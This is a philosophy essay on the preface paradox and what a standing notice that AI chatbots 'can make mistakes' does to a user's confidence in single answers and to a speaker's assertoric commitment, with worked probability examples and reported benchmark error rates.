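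This reply relies heavily on how plain admissions sound, and Wilder's preface, which doesn't contain "surely", is a counterexample. Kim could say that Wilder meant misprints, which Kim sets aside because they are not errors in what the author believes. But the clerk's complaints file is a much better source than Bill's hunch. If the file lists ten wrong times among the last thousand, the clerk knows what the evidence is and where it came from, and a better record next year would weaken that evidence.

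Kim also replies that if past mistakes count as statistical evidence, the preface may turn into a version of the lottery paradox. He agrees with the philosopher Sharon Ryan that nobody can rationally believe that a particular lottery ticket will lose. By analogy, the author could not rationally believe each claim in the book.

On Kim's view, if the clerk put up the sign only from a general sense of being fallible, it does not express a rational belief, and the clerk can still rationally believe all 500 times. But if the sign is based on a measured error rate, the clerk may have no right to believe any of them. A company that has tested its chatbot and counted the mistakes is in the same position as a clerk with a measured error rate.

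Kim suggests in a footnote that even saying at the outset that one's assertions might be wrong weakens the force of the statements that follow. If so, a notice that AI answers "may" be wrong would weaken every answer. Elsewhere he describes prefaces more favorably, as invitations to argue with the book. He contrasts them with the preface to the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein calls the truth of the book's thoughts "unassailable and definitive" and so presents the book as an oracle.

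### Close to the truth

Gustavo Cevolani thinks we have misunderstood what authors believe about their books. He says that an author who publishes a book accepts it as the closest available approximation to the truth, and that the preface only adds that the book may still be false. A close approximation has to say a lot as well as avoid mistakes, so Newton's theory, though strictly false, is closer to the truth than the correct but much less informative statement that planets orbit the sun.

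Cevolani makes this precise for a book that consists of independent factual claims. Let n be the number of basic facts about the subject, T the number that the book gets right and F the number that it gets wrong. Its closeness to the truth is then

(T − φF) / n

where φ (phi) is a positive number that sets how heavily errors count. Suppose that there are 1,000 facts and φ is 9. A book with 990 correct claims and 10 false ones scores 0.90. A cautious book that makes only 100 claims, all correct, scores 0.10.

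An author doesn't know which claims are false, but can estimate the score from their credences. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the author's credence in it is above φ/(φ + 1), which here is 0.9. The calculation doesn't depend on the chance that every claim is true, so an author with a credence of 0.99 in each of the 1,000 claims should include all of them, even though the book will almost certainly contain an error.

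Many readers will object that this is accepting a book rather than believing it. An engineer can accept Newton's theory for designing a bridge without believing that it is true. Cevolani replies that the engineer accepts the theory for its usefulness, whereas the book's author aims at truth, as believers do. But a quiz contestant who guesses also aims at truth, and may not believe their answer.

Cevolani says that accepting the book is compatible with believing that it will turn out to be false, but later says that the author rejects the preface statement that the book contains a falsehood. If the author does believe that the book is false, their beliefs are inconsistent again. If not, Cevolani, like Kim, still has to explain why corrections from readers should not lead the author to believe it.

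Hannes Leitgeb has proposed the opposite solution, in which the author believes the preface statement but not the whole book. By publishing, the author accepts only that the vast majority of the claims are true. With four claims, for example, the author might accept that at least three are true, without accepting any particular three. This weaker claim can be highly probable, and it is consistent with the book containing an error. Cevolani objects that it gives too little information about the book's subject. Lissia and Sprenger object, more damagingly, that Leitgeb's author does not believe any specific claim in the book.

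Dale Jacquette's *Logic of the Preface Paradox* rejects the idea that the author merely hopes for a book without errors, and argues that adding "every effort has been made" to remove them does not help. Jacquette instead ties each belief to its evidence. The book is probably free of errors judging by the checking and refereeing, but probably not judging by what happened to earlier books. He holds that these beliefs don't contradict each other, just as two election forecasts don't when one is based on voters' habit of alternating between parties and the other on exit polls.

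Anyone who has to bet on the election will want to use both sources, though. Jacquette concedes that the paradox returns if we pool all the author's evidence, unless one side outweighs the other. He expects the evidence of error to be stronger in most cases, since one false claim is enough to put an error in a long text. This may settle whether the author should believe that the whole book is free of errors, but it leaves Makinson's puzzle unsolved, because the pooled evidence can still strongly support each claim individually.

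The three proposals differ on what the clerk stands by. For Cevolani, the clerk stands by the 500 times as the best available account of the day's trains, which includes the 10.15 because the clerk's credence in it was high enough. For Jacquette, the clerk bases the 10.15 on the timetable and the sign on the complaints file. If Leitgeb is right, the clerk vouches for nearly all the times but not for the 10.15 in particular, so a passenger who asks about that train gets no assurance about it.

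### Knowing one thing at a time

The paradox also has a version for knowledge. Hong (2023), in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, imagines Xin, who fills a book with things she takes herself to know, such as that there is a dog in her backyard, that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and that the square root of 2 is irrational. She suspects that the book contains several errors. Then God tells her that everything in it is true except one claim.

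Suppose Xin knows every true claim in the book. She also knows, because God told her, that exactly one claim in it is false. She could then deduce which one it is by eliminating the others. But this is absurd, since God gave her no clue about where the mistake was. So there must be at least one true claim in the book that she does not know.

Perhaps she knew them all and lost some of that knowledge when she received God's message. Hong argues that this would be very strange. If Xin had 1,000 independent beliefs and a credence of 0.99 in each, she would expect about ten errors. Learning that there is only one raises her credence in each belief to 0.999. Hong compares her to someone who invites 1,000 reliable friends to a party and believes what each says about coming. If you can know that John will be there while expecting a few friends to change their minds, you should still know it after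 learning that only one will.

Hong concludes that Xin never knew all the true claims, however careful she was, and that the rest of us are no better off. He is confident that at least one belief he picked up in the past week from friends, the news and a few chapters of a book is false, but he has no idea which. He calls the resulting view, that we do not know a lot, Socraticism.

Hong softens this by making knowledge relative to a question. When the question is whether the first claim in the book is true, Xin can know that it is, provided it is true and much more probable than its denial (Hong's illustration is "more than ten times as probable"). When the question is about the second claim, she can know that one. But she cannot know everything in the book relative to any single question. If her credence in each claim is 0.99 and the claims are independent, then on the ten-times threshold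 she could know that nine of them are all true, but not ten, because the chance of an error among ten is too high.

It may seem obvious that some people know a lot, since we might tell someone who wants to learn physics to ask Jill because she "knows a lot about physics". Hong replies that this sentence can be true in the way that "Every reporter went to a local bar" can be true when the reporters are in different cities and each went to a bar in their own city. Likewise, for many claims about physics, Jill knows whether the claim is true when that claim is in question.

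Some philosophers would say that Xin knows every true claim in her book. They can appeal to Timothy Williamson's view that our evidence is exactly what we know, so these claims would all be certain on her evidence. Hong objects with an example. Anne has seen 1,000 green emeralds and Bill has seen 2,000, and both know on that basis that all emeralds are green. Bill seems to have more evidence for this than Anne, but if whatever they know is part of their evidence, both already have the strongest evidence possible.

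A supporter of the threshold view has an easier reply, which is to reject Hong's assumption that whoever knows several things is in a position to know whatever follows from them together. Someone who has given up the conjunction principle for belief may be willing to give this up too. Hong thinks that this gives up too much. He repeats a joke of Saul Kripke's, who would produce a faultless deduction and then exclaim that he had committed "the fallacy of logical deduction". But Hong's own account allows such deductions only within a single question. Xin cannot automatically combine what she knows in answer to one question with what she knows in answer to another, so in practice Hong gives up some of the same reasoning.

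He treats Makinson's original puzzle the same way. The author may believe the preface statement, and may believe each claim when it is the one in question, but there is no context in which the author rationally believes all of them. This fits the clerk's case because passengers ask one at a time. The clerk can know that the train leaves at 10.15 when somebody asks about it, and the sign can be true all day. Chatbot users also tend to ask one question at a time, whereas an author asserts a whole book at once.

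### What happens to the single claim

On all these answers, admitting error gives the author no reason to withdraw any particular claim. The answers differ on whether the author may go on believing each claim and, if so, which assumption about rational belief must be given up.

| Answer | Believe each claim? | Believe the preface statement? | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makinson (1965) | Yes | Yes | The rationality of the whole set |
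| Threshold view | Yes | Yes, if the book is long enough | The conjunction principle |
| Lissia and Sprenger | Yes | Yes | Part of the conjunction principle and of modus ponens |
| Kim | Yes, unless the case is like a lottery | No | The belief that there are errors |
| Cevolani | Yes, as part of the best approximation | No, on his later statement | The belief that there are errors |
| Leitgeb | No, only that most are true | Yes | Belief in the particular claims |
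| Jacquette | Yes | Yes | The assumption that both beliefs rest on the same evidence |
| Hong | Yes, one question at a time | Yes | Believing all the claims in one context |

Most of them therefore let the clerk stand by the 10.15. The main challenge to this comes from Leitgeb, and from Kim's suggestion that a record of past errors makes the claims like lottery tickets. Kim's suggestion matters a good deal for chatbots.

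The evidence that a lottery ticket will lose is purely statistical, and is the same for every ticket. Hong notes that philosophers often use one of these facts to explain why we don't know that a ticket will lose, and that neither is true of Xin's evidence. Her belief about the dog comes from seeing it, and her belief about the date of the battle comes from somebody telling her. The same is true of the clerk, who looked up the 10.15 in a timetable.

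A traveller who knows only that a chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time has much weaker evidence for the 10.15, because that figure would equally support any other answer the chatbot might have given. The threshold view still allows the traveller to believe the answer, since 0.99 is a high credence whatever its source, but Ryan's view of lottery tickets suggests that this belief would not be rational. If the chatbot links to the official timetable and the traveller reads the time there, the evidence is specific to that train, and the comparison with a lottery no longer applies.

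## How much should the notice lower confidence in a single answer?

The notice should hardly lower the traveller's confidence in a single answer if the traveller already has a rough idea of how often the chatbot is wrong. To show this, we treat the notice as evidence and compare how probable the 10.15 is before and after the traveller reads it. We first assume that errors are independent, but real errors often come in groups, which changes some of the results.

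### What an admission of error does to one claim

Take 50 claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all 50 are true is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

Somebody with a credence of 0.99 in each claim should therefore have a credence of only about 0.605 in the whole set.

Now suppose an auditor checks all 50 claims and reports that at least one is false, without saying which. How confident should the person be in the first claim?

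Let p be the chance that each claim is true, and n the number of claims. All n are true with probability pⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − pⁿ. The first claim is true with probability p, but this includes the case in which every claim is true. Taking that case away leaves p − pⁿ, which is the chance that the first claim is true and the error lies elsewhere. Since the auditor has ruled out the case with no errors, the chance that the first claim is true is now

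(p − pⁿ) / (1 − pⁿ)

For p = 0.99, this gives the following results.

| Number of claims the auditor's report covers | Chance that a given claim is true |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

With two claims, learning that at least one is false lowers the person's credence in each to about a half, because they can't tell which is wrong. With 1,000 claims, they already expected about ten errors, so learning that there is at least one lowers their credence in each claim by less than one in a million. An admission of error therefore lowers confidence in a single answer less when it covers more answers.

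An admission of error like the one in Makinson's preface example is most plausible in a long book, where it also lowers confidence in each claim the least. Whatever philosophers decide about believing all the claims together, the preface gives a reader almost no new reason to doubt a particular page.

The formula also depends on how the person learns of the error. The auditor would have reported no error if there had been none, but a company would display its notice even if every answer were true. So a traveller who has asked only two questions should not drop to a credence of 0.50 on seeing the notice. If the traveller knows that the chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time, their credence in the 10.15 should stay at 0.99.

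### When every service has a notice

Most travellers don't know how accurate their chatbot is, and might hope that the notice would help them find out. Suppose there are two services. One gives true answers 99 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, and the traveller thinks it equally likely that they are using either. Their credence in the 10.15 should be halfway between the two figures:

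(0.5 × 0.99) + (0.5 × 0.80) = 0.895

The traveller then reads the notice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely that evidence would be on each hypothesis. Both services always display the notice, so its probability is 1 either way:

P(accurate service | notice) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Because both the more accurate and the less accurate service display the notice, the traveller is no closer to knowing which one they are using, and their credence in the 10.15 remains 0.895. If only the less accurate service displayed a notice, seeing one would identify that service, and the traveller's credence should fall to 0.80.

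Checking answers is a much better way for the traveller to tell which service they are using. A wrong answer is 20 times as likely from the 80 per cent service as from the 99 per cent one. If the traveller checks one answer and finds it wrong, the probability that they are using the 99 per cent service falls from 50 to just under 5 per cent, and their credence in the next answer falls to about 0.81. If they check ten answers and all are right, that probability rises to about 89 per cent, and their credence in the next answer rises to about 0.97.

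People who have never used AI can learn something from a notice if they think a computer might never be wrong. Suppose a newcomer thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be perfect or to be right 90 per cent of the time, and assumes that a perfect chatbot would have no notice. When they first see the notice, their confidence in an answer should fall from 0.95 to 0.90. Seeing it again under the next answer should not lower their confidence further, and the notice doesn't help them choose between two imperfect services.

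Services with similar warnings can differ a good deal in accuracy. Euronews (2025) reported an audit from August of that year in which 17 per cent of Gemini's answers contained a falsehood, compared with about 35 per cent of Copilot's. Both services carry a warning that they can make mistakes, so a user comparing the two warnings would have had no reason to prefer either. Those figures are old, and the services have changed since.

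The same problem arises when a company improves its service. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google's search summaries were correct 85 per cent of the time in tests in October and 91 per cent in February, after Google had upgraded the model behind them. The notice "AI responses may include mistakes" is equally true at both rates.

### How often current systems are wrong

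No single error rate applies to all AI answers. The measured rate depends on which questions the testers ask, whether the system can search the web, and whether the testers count individual false claims or answers with at least one false claim.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran the tests of AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that Oumi ran Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. GPT-5 compared each summary with the known answer, and people checked a small sample of its judgements. Oumi could assess 1,609 queries for the newer version, and about 9 per cent of the summaries gave the wrong answer.

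That figure concerns only the answer to the question. The summaries also made other claims, and a second AI model checked these against the cited sources, which supported only 67 per cent of 4,876 claims. Unsupported claims may still be true, so this doesn't mean a third of them were false. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its listed answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 per cent of their usual result on Google's own corrected version. This addresses the complaint about wrong answers better than the one about what people search for.

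*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test of what models can recall, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 per cent correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must get about 12 per cent wrong. It declines to answer the other 9 per cent or is only partly right. Excluding those, its answers are right about 87 per cent of the time.

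The same test has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rounded scores imply a rate of 12 out of 21, or about 57 per cent, although the model gets most questions right. Anyone who took this rate as the chance that an answer was false would be far too suspicious.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and used another model with web access to look for factual errors. AIgazine reports that 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. The claim-level figure is close to the 1 per cent in the worked example above.

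OpenAI's figures for its newer, better models are harder to use because they compare error rates without stating them. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. Responses with at least one factual error were about 62 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free users, and 68 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the old model's rate was 30 per cent, Sol's would be about 10 per cent, and if it was 3 per cent, Sol's would be about 1 per cent.

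At the other extreme, Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 per cent of cases. If we count every failure as a false answer, p is 0.43. The table applies the formula to this and the other rates, again assuming independence.

| Test | p | All of ten true | One given answer true, if at least one of ten is false |
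|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, single claims | 0.992 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| AI Overviews, SimpleQA | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Major models, financial questions | 0.43 | under 0.001 | 0.43 |

The admission lowers confidence most when the system is most accurate. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, an error among ten claims is unlikely, and learning that there is one lowers credence in each claim from 0.992 to 0.90. With the financial questions, at least one error in ten is almost certain anyway, so learning of it changes almost nothing. A user should already be more inclined to reject an answer to one of those questions than to believe it.

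These rates contain errors too, because most of the tests use AI models as judges. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 606 statements, but an audit found that 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were mistakes by the checker. The rest reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. OpenAI and Oumi used other checkers, which may be more accurate, but small differences between reported rates still deserve little weight.

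### Errors that come in groups

In the calculations so far, every answer was equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead the traveller asks ten questions. Nine are about settled facts, such as the distance from London to York, and each answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. The tenth is about a timetable that changed last week, and that answer has a 90 per cent chance. If the traveller learns that at least one of the ten is false, the timetable answer is about 93 per cent likely to be false. Each of the others is still 99 per cent likely to be true.

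This follows from a more general version of the formula. Once we learn that a set of independent answers contains at least one error, the chance that a particular answer is false is its original chance of being false divided by the original chance that the set contains at least one error. Most of the doubt therefore goes to the weakest answer. A traveller who knew which answer that was could check it and rely on the other nine, but the footer is the same under all ten and doesn't show which one to check.

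Error rates can differ greatly between kinds of question. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, four of the models tested in June, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, made no counted errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time. NewsGuard chose claims that were likely to mislead, so its figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots get train times wrong.

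For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but the mistakes included presenting outdated information as current and stating a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Train times also change and can depend on the day, so the traveller has more reason to check a 10.15 departure time than the distance to York.

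The cardiology study found patterns in the errors within a single subject. Of the 59 errors that experts confirmed, about 42 per cent involved numerical thresholds, another 24 per cent involved the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10 per cent were invented attributions. A doctor using such a system would do well to check the numbers first. Of the 59 errors, 31 appeared in all four arms of the study, so asking again in a slightly different set-up would often have produced the same mistake.

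How much the notice should lower confidence also depends on what the system has to do with its sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research assistants made up of several AI components. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that took snippets from one document at a time made mistakes in 3.8 per cent of its outputs. When the system summarised all the documents found for a query, the rate was 62 per cent. These mistakes include faulty citations as well as false content. The snippets and summaries could end up in the same report under the same notice.

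Errors that cluster in the same responses also make it harder to estimate the error rate per response from the error rate per claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, gives an error rate of 4.5 per cent per claim for the model gpt-5-thinking and an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, or about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent and every response had that length, about 29 per cent of responses would contain an error. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8 per cent of responses. Some of the gap must come from minor errors, which count in the rate per claim but not in the rate per response. The rest may come from responses that contain several errors each.

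Companies could replace "can make mistakes" with a percentage, which would at least help users compare services but would still hide a lot. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. The models got the content wrong in 50.9 to 56.5 per cent of the clauses they correctly detected, a range that the study describes as too narrow to guide a choice between them. When the study also counted invented clauses, the model with the lowest error rate became the one with the highest.

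A label that varied with the answer could be more useful than a standing notice. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied designs that attach a confidence level or sources to each response. If a chatbot's percentages matched how often it was right, the traveller would have good reason to rely on an answer labelled "85 per cent" and check one labelled "30 per cent". Some interviewees thought such a percentage meant how much of the response was accurate, so designers would also have to explain what it measured.

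### Credence and commitment

Even a perfect label would settle only how much the traveller should believe the answer, not what the speaker has committed to by giving it. If every regular passenger knows that a station clerk is right only 80 per cent of the time, a sensible passenger who hears the clerk say "It leaves at 10.15" will be 80 per cent confident that it does. The clerk has still made the same assertion as a more careful colleague who uses the same words, and has the same duty to withdraw it if it proves false.

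Conversely, a speaker can commit only weakly to a claim that the hearer has good reason to believe. If the careful colleague says "I think it leaves at 10.15", a passenger who knows how good the colleague's guesses are may have a credence of 0.99. But by hedging, the colleague has promised less than the unreliable clerk did. We therefore can't work out how far a notice reduces a speaker's commitment from how far it should reduce a hearer's credence.

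The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that two publishers sued Google over summaries that falsely linked them to scams. Part of Google's defence was that users generally knew not to trust AI information blindly and could check the sources. The Regional Court of Munich held Google liable, in a decision that was not yet final in June. In the court's view, readers' ability to check a statement did not normally free Google from answering for it. The ruling concerns legal liability, which is different from assertoric commitment.

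## What does an assertion commit a speaker to, and can a general notice reduce it?

An assertion commits a speaker to a particular claim, and on most theories a general notice does not cancel that commitment. The notice may still affect how much the hearer should rely on the claim without checking it, and how much the speaker owes if the claim is wrong.

A human speaker is the easier case to start with, because whether a chatbot can assert anything is a separate question. The station clerk has replaced the old sign with one worded like the notices on AI services: "Our staff can make mistakes. Please check important information." A passenger asks about trains to York, and the clerk says, "The next train leaves at 10.15." What has the clerk committed to by saying this, and does the sign reduce that commitment?

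Some theories of assertion concern what a speaker needs to assert something properly, and others concern what the speaker owes afterwards. The philosopher John MacFarlane calls these requirements "upstream" and "downstream" norms, as Shapiro explains in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (2018). Shapiro thinks the contrast is less clear than it seems, but it is useful here because a notice might relax the upstream norms without affecting the downstream ones.

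### What the clerk needs before speaking

Timothy Williamson holds that we should assert only what we know. One piece of evidence for this knowledge norm is that we can ask "How do you know?" of nearly anyone who tells us something, as if they were supposed to know it. It also seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket lost when our only evidence is the odds, however long they are.

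Critics find the norm too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes someone who reads 4.35 from a café clock and tells another person the time. It is 4.35, but the clock stopped days ago, so the speaker is right by luck and doesn't know the time. The answer still seems proper. In another example, someone says "I have a cat at home" with no way of knowing that thieves have just taken it. Keith DeRose replies that in such cases the speaker has broken the norm but doesn't deserve blame, because they had good reason to think they were keeping it.

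The knowledge norm requires the clerk to know that the train leaves at 10.15, with or without the sign. On Williamson's view, part of what makes something an assertion is that the norm applies to it, and it still applies when a speaker breaks it. Since nobody can know something false, a sign about mistakes is in effect an admission that staff sometimes break the norm, which does not change what the norm requires.

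*Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* builds on Williamson's account and suggests that being committed to the truth of a claim means having an obligation to ensure that it is true. If so, a warning doesn't discharge the obligation, just as a caretaker who has to ensure that the doors are locked can't do it by putting up a sign saying that caretakers sometimes forget.

Other philosophers think assertion requires less than knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that we should say what we believe, and that belief can require very little confidence. In one of their examples, Liam has a credence of 0.55 that John will bring Indian food to dinner, and lower credences in Chinese, Thai and Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam can say, "He'll bring Indian." They also adapt the preface paradox. Each of the ninety-eight people who accepted invitations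 to the Met Gala will very probably come, but it is unlikely that all of them will. Yet "Ninety-eight" seems a fine answer when someone asks how many guests there will be.

Mandelkern and Dorst explain this by saying that speakers trade accuracy against informativeness, and that the standard for asserting something varies with the context. If they are right, the clerk's sign might help lower the standard at the ticket desk, so that a reasonable guess is good enough. The clerk could then properly say "10.15" based on a half-remembered timetable.

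But a weaker standard for making a claim does not make the claim itself weaker. Mandelkern and Dorst argue against reading an unspoken "I think" into such flat guesses. They say that "I think that Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds fine, whereas "Joe will win, but I don't know" does not. If the second sentence contained a silent "I think", it should sound fine too. So even if the sign lets the clerk speak on weaker evidence, the clerk still asserts that the train leaves at 10.15.

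The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists Sanford Goldberg among several philosophers who suggest that different standards apply to assertions in different contexts. Suppose you defrost a curry that you are fairly sure you once cooked for a vegan dinner. You could tell a friend who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in it, but you would need to be much surer before saying so to a friend with a deadly dairy allergy. A notice may be part of the context, but so is what could go wrong. The clerk's sign is the same for every passenger, but a casual answer that is good enough for someone with an hour to spare is not good enough for someone who must catch the last train home.

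The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews some experimental evidence about upstream norms. In a 2013 study by John Turri, a woman called Maria wrongly believes she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants said she should not tell a guest that she has it, which seemed to support a norm requiring truth. Reuter and Brössel pointed out in 2019 that Maria knew her inventory was occasionally mistaken, and that participants had said what she "should" say rather than what she was permitted to say. When Reuter and Brössel changed these features, most people found the false statement acceptable.

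Maria's inventory is much like a timetable that the clerk knows has occasional errors. The results suggest that a known risk of error may make people less willing to approve of a flat statement, although the change of wording may explain some or all of the difference. The results don't show how people would judge a speaker who had warned the hearer about the risk.

### What the clerk owes afterwards

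The American philosopher C. S. Peirce compared asserting something to signing an affidavit, a sworn statement that exposes the signer to penalties if it is false. In ordinary conversation the penalty is usually a loss of trust. Peirce wrote that a person who asserts something untrue "forfeits in a measure his reputation for veracity".

Robert Brandom describes assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. As Shapiro explains, the clerk who says "10.15" takes on a duty to defend the claim against appropriate challenges and allows other people to repeat it on the clerk's authority. If the passenger tells a friend about the 10.15 and the friend asks how they know, the passenger can properly answer "The clerk told me", which passes the job of defending the claim back to the clerk.

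A speaker can be subject to Peirce's penalties without having Brandom's duty to give reasons. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili imagines a colleague at dinner who says of two absent co-workers, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." If someone asks how the colleague knows, "I don't, it's only a guess" is an acceptable reply. But if the colleague never invited one of the pair and had begged the other to stay late at the office, the other diners could rightly criticise the false suggestion, even though it was only a guess. Marsili concludes that someone who makes an assertion must both accept criticism if it is false and respond when others question whether it is true.

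Neither Peirce's theory nor Brandom's implies that a speaker must pay for the damage a false claim causes. Shapiro points out that a real guarantee, such as a manufacturer's, commits the guarantor to some compensation, whereas the penalty Peirce had in mind need not compensate anyone. A clerk who answers for a passenger's reliance must at least accept blame and some loss of trust. Whether the clerk or the railway should also pay for a taxi depends on other things, such as the clerk's job, any promises the railway has made, and the law.

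According to MacFarlane, a speaker can escape the commitment only by withdrawing the assertion. The sign can't be a withdrawal of the clerk's claim about the 10.15, because it went up before the clerk made that claim. People also stop relying on the word of someone who often makes claims lightly and withdraws them as soon as anyone objects.

### When the setting removes the guarantee

Thomas Carson's theory of lying gives more support to the view that a notice reduces commitment. According to *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson defines a liar as someone who says something they believe to be false or probably false in a context where they "warrant" its truth, meaning that they explicitly or implicitly promise or guarantee that it is true. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson describes a similar condition as assuring others that what one says is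 true.

On this view, the guarantee comes partly from the setting, and some settings remove it. Carson considers two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, and each knows the other does too. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", neither takes it as a guarantee. If a shared understanding can remove the guarantee between negotiators, perhaps a notice that everyone has seen can remove it at a ticket desk.

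However, the negotiators expect each other's statements about price to be untrue, while the clerk's passengers ask about the York train because they expect a true answer, even though they know that staff make mistakes. A guarantee is also compatible with admitting that things go wrong. A manufacturer can guarantee every one of its kettles while saying that a few will break, and customers want the guarantee because some kettles do break.

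A notice would need different wording to remove the guarantee in Carson's sense. The statement in Microsoft's old terms that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" came much closer, because it described what the answers were for. If the clerk's sign read "Train times at this desk are for entertainment only", passengers who believed it would not take "10.15" as a guarantee.

### Why a notice might weaken every answer

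A general remark can change the force of many later statements. Marsili imagines agreeing, in the spirit of Jonathan Swift, to argue that it is commendable to eat children. Other people may then demand reasons for each claim, but they can't fairly blame the speaker if a claim is false. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a quiz contestant who says they don't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host tells them to guess, and the contestant replies, "The war started in 1760." The reply contains no hedge, but everyone knows from the exchange that it is a guess. A notice might similarly set the terms on which a service gives its answers.

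A hedge can also cover more than one sentence. Someone who begins a story with "This is only as far as I remember" doesn't have to repeat it with every detail. We could think of a standing notice as a hedge of this kind that covers many more statements. Kim's suggestion about opening disclaimers is consistent with this view.

The sign also gave the passenger fair warning. They had a chance to read it and could have checked the departure board. If they ran for the train without checking, they accepted a risk that the sign had mentioned, so it may seem unfair to hold the clerk to the answer as if there had been no sign.

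Rudy Hiller doubts that a speaker can take on a responsibility and disown it in the same sentence. "I promise to do it, but it depends on whether I feel like it" is not a promise. By the same reasoning, "It leaves at 10.15, but don't hold us to that" might not commit the clerk to anything. Shapiro replies that promising and asserting differ. To promise something, a speaker must present themselves as intending to do it, and the second half of Rudy Hiller's example takes that back. A speaker who asserts something need not present themselves as accepting responsibility for it, because the responsibility comes with the assertion. In any case, most of the short notices on AI services only mention mistakes and ask people to check, without disowning responsibility.

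The debate and the quiz are also imperfect models for the ticket desk, because everybody understands that the speaker isn't trying to inform them. A speaker who says "as far as I remember" is a closer match, because that speaker is trying to inform people. But the speaker also tells them that all the details come from memory, so they can judge how much to trust it. The clerk's sign gives passengers no such information about the 10.15.

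### Why each answer might keep its full force

A hedge reduces a speaker's commitment to a particular claim, and hedges are useful because speakers do not attach them to everything. The sign covers every answer equally, including the clerk's statement that today is Tuesday, and it would be strange if the sign made the clerk less committed to that statement.

Hedges also remain informative when the sign is up. A passenger who has read it will notice the difference between "It leaves at 10.15" and "I think it leaves at 10.15". If the sign had the effect of adding "I think" to everything staff say, both answers would give the passenger the same information.

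The sign may seem to conflict with the clerk's answers taken together, so it matters whether being committed to each answer commits the clerk to all of them together. Suppose the clerk gives 500 answers in a day. Brandom holds that speakers are committed to what follows from their claims, even if they haven't noticed it. *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* (Skovgaard-Olsen, 2015) extends this to logical consequences. "All 500 answers are right" follows logically from the 500 separate answers, so on this view the clerk is committed to that as well.

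An author who admits in the preface that the book contains errors would then have conflicting commitments. Skovgaard-Olsen suggests that readers keep two records of what the author is committed to defending. One contains the claims in the chapters, and the other covers the preface, where the author comments on those claims as a reviewer might. The record for the preface is inconsistent, but the conflict does not spread to the chapters. A reader who wants to challenge the author on some topic should turn to the relevant chapter and can ignore the preface.

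He has good reason to keep the records apart, since we normally stop treating claims as a safe basis for further inquiry once we find that they conflict. With a single record, one honest sentence in a preface would make a whole book unusable. The clerk's new sign, unlike the old one, doesn't create this problem, because it doesn't state that any of the day's times are wrong.

Even when commitments conflict, they do not cancel each other. Brandom compares incompatible claims to promises to be in two different places at once. Someone who has promised to meet one friend in York and another in Leeds at noon can't keep both promises, but the clash does not release them from either. Similarly, a clerk who could not defend all 500 times together would still have to defend the 10.15 to a passenger who asked about it.

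The law professor Kevin Clermont also holds that someone committed to each claim is committed to all of them together, but he denies that this conflicts with admitting error. *Beliefs and Probabilities* (Clermont 2023) treats the claims in a book as beliefs and the admission of error as a statement of probability. On his rule, a belief in two claims together is as strong as the weaker of the two. If someone believes one claim to degree 0.8 and another to degree 0.7, they believe both to degree 0.7, whereas multiplying probabilities would give 0.56. The clerk could therefore stand by all 500 times together, though a passenger who would lose money if any of them were wrong would do better to check the complaints file.

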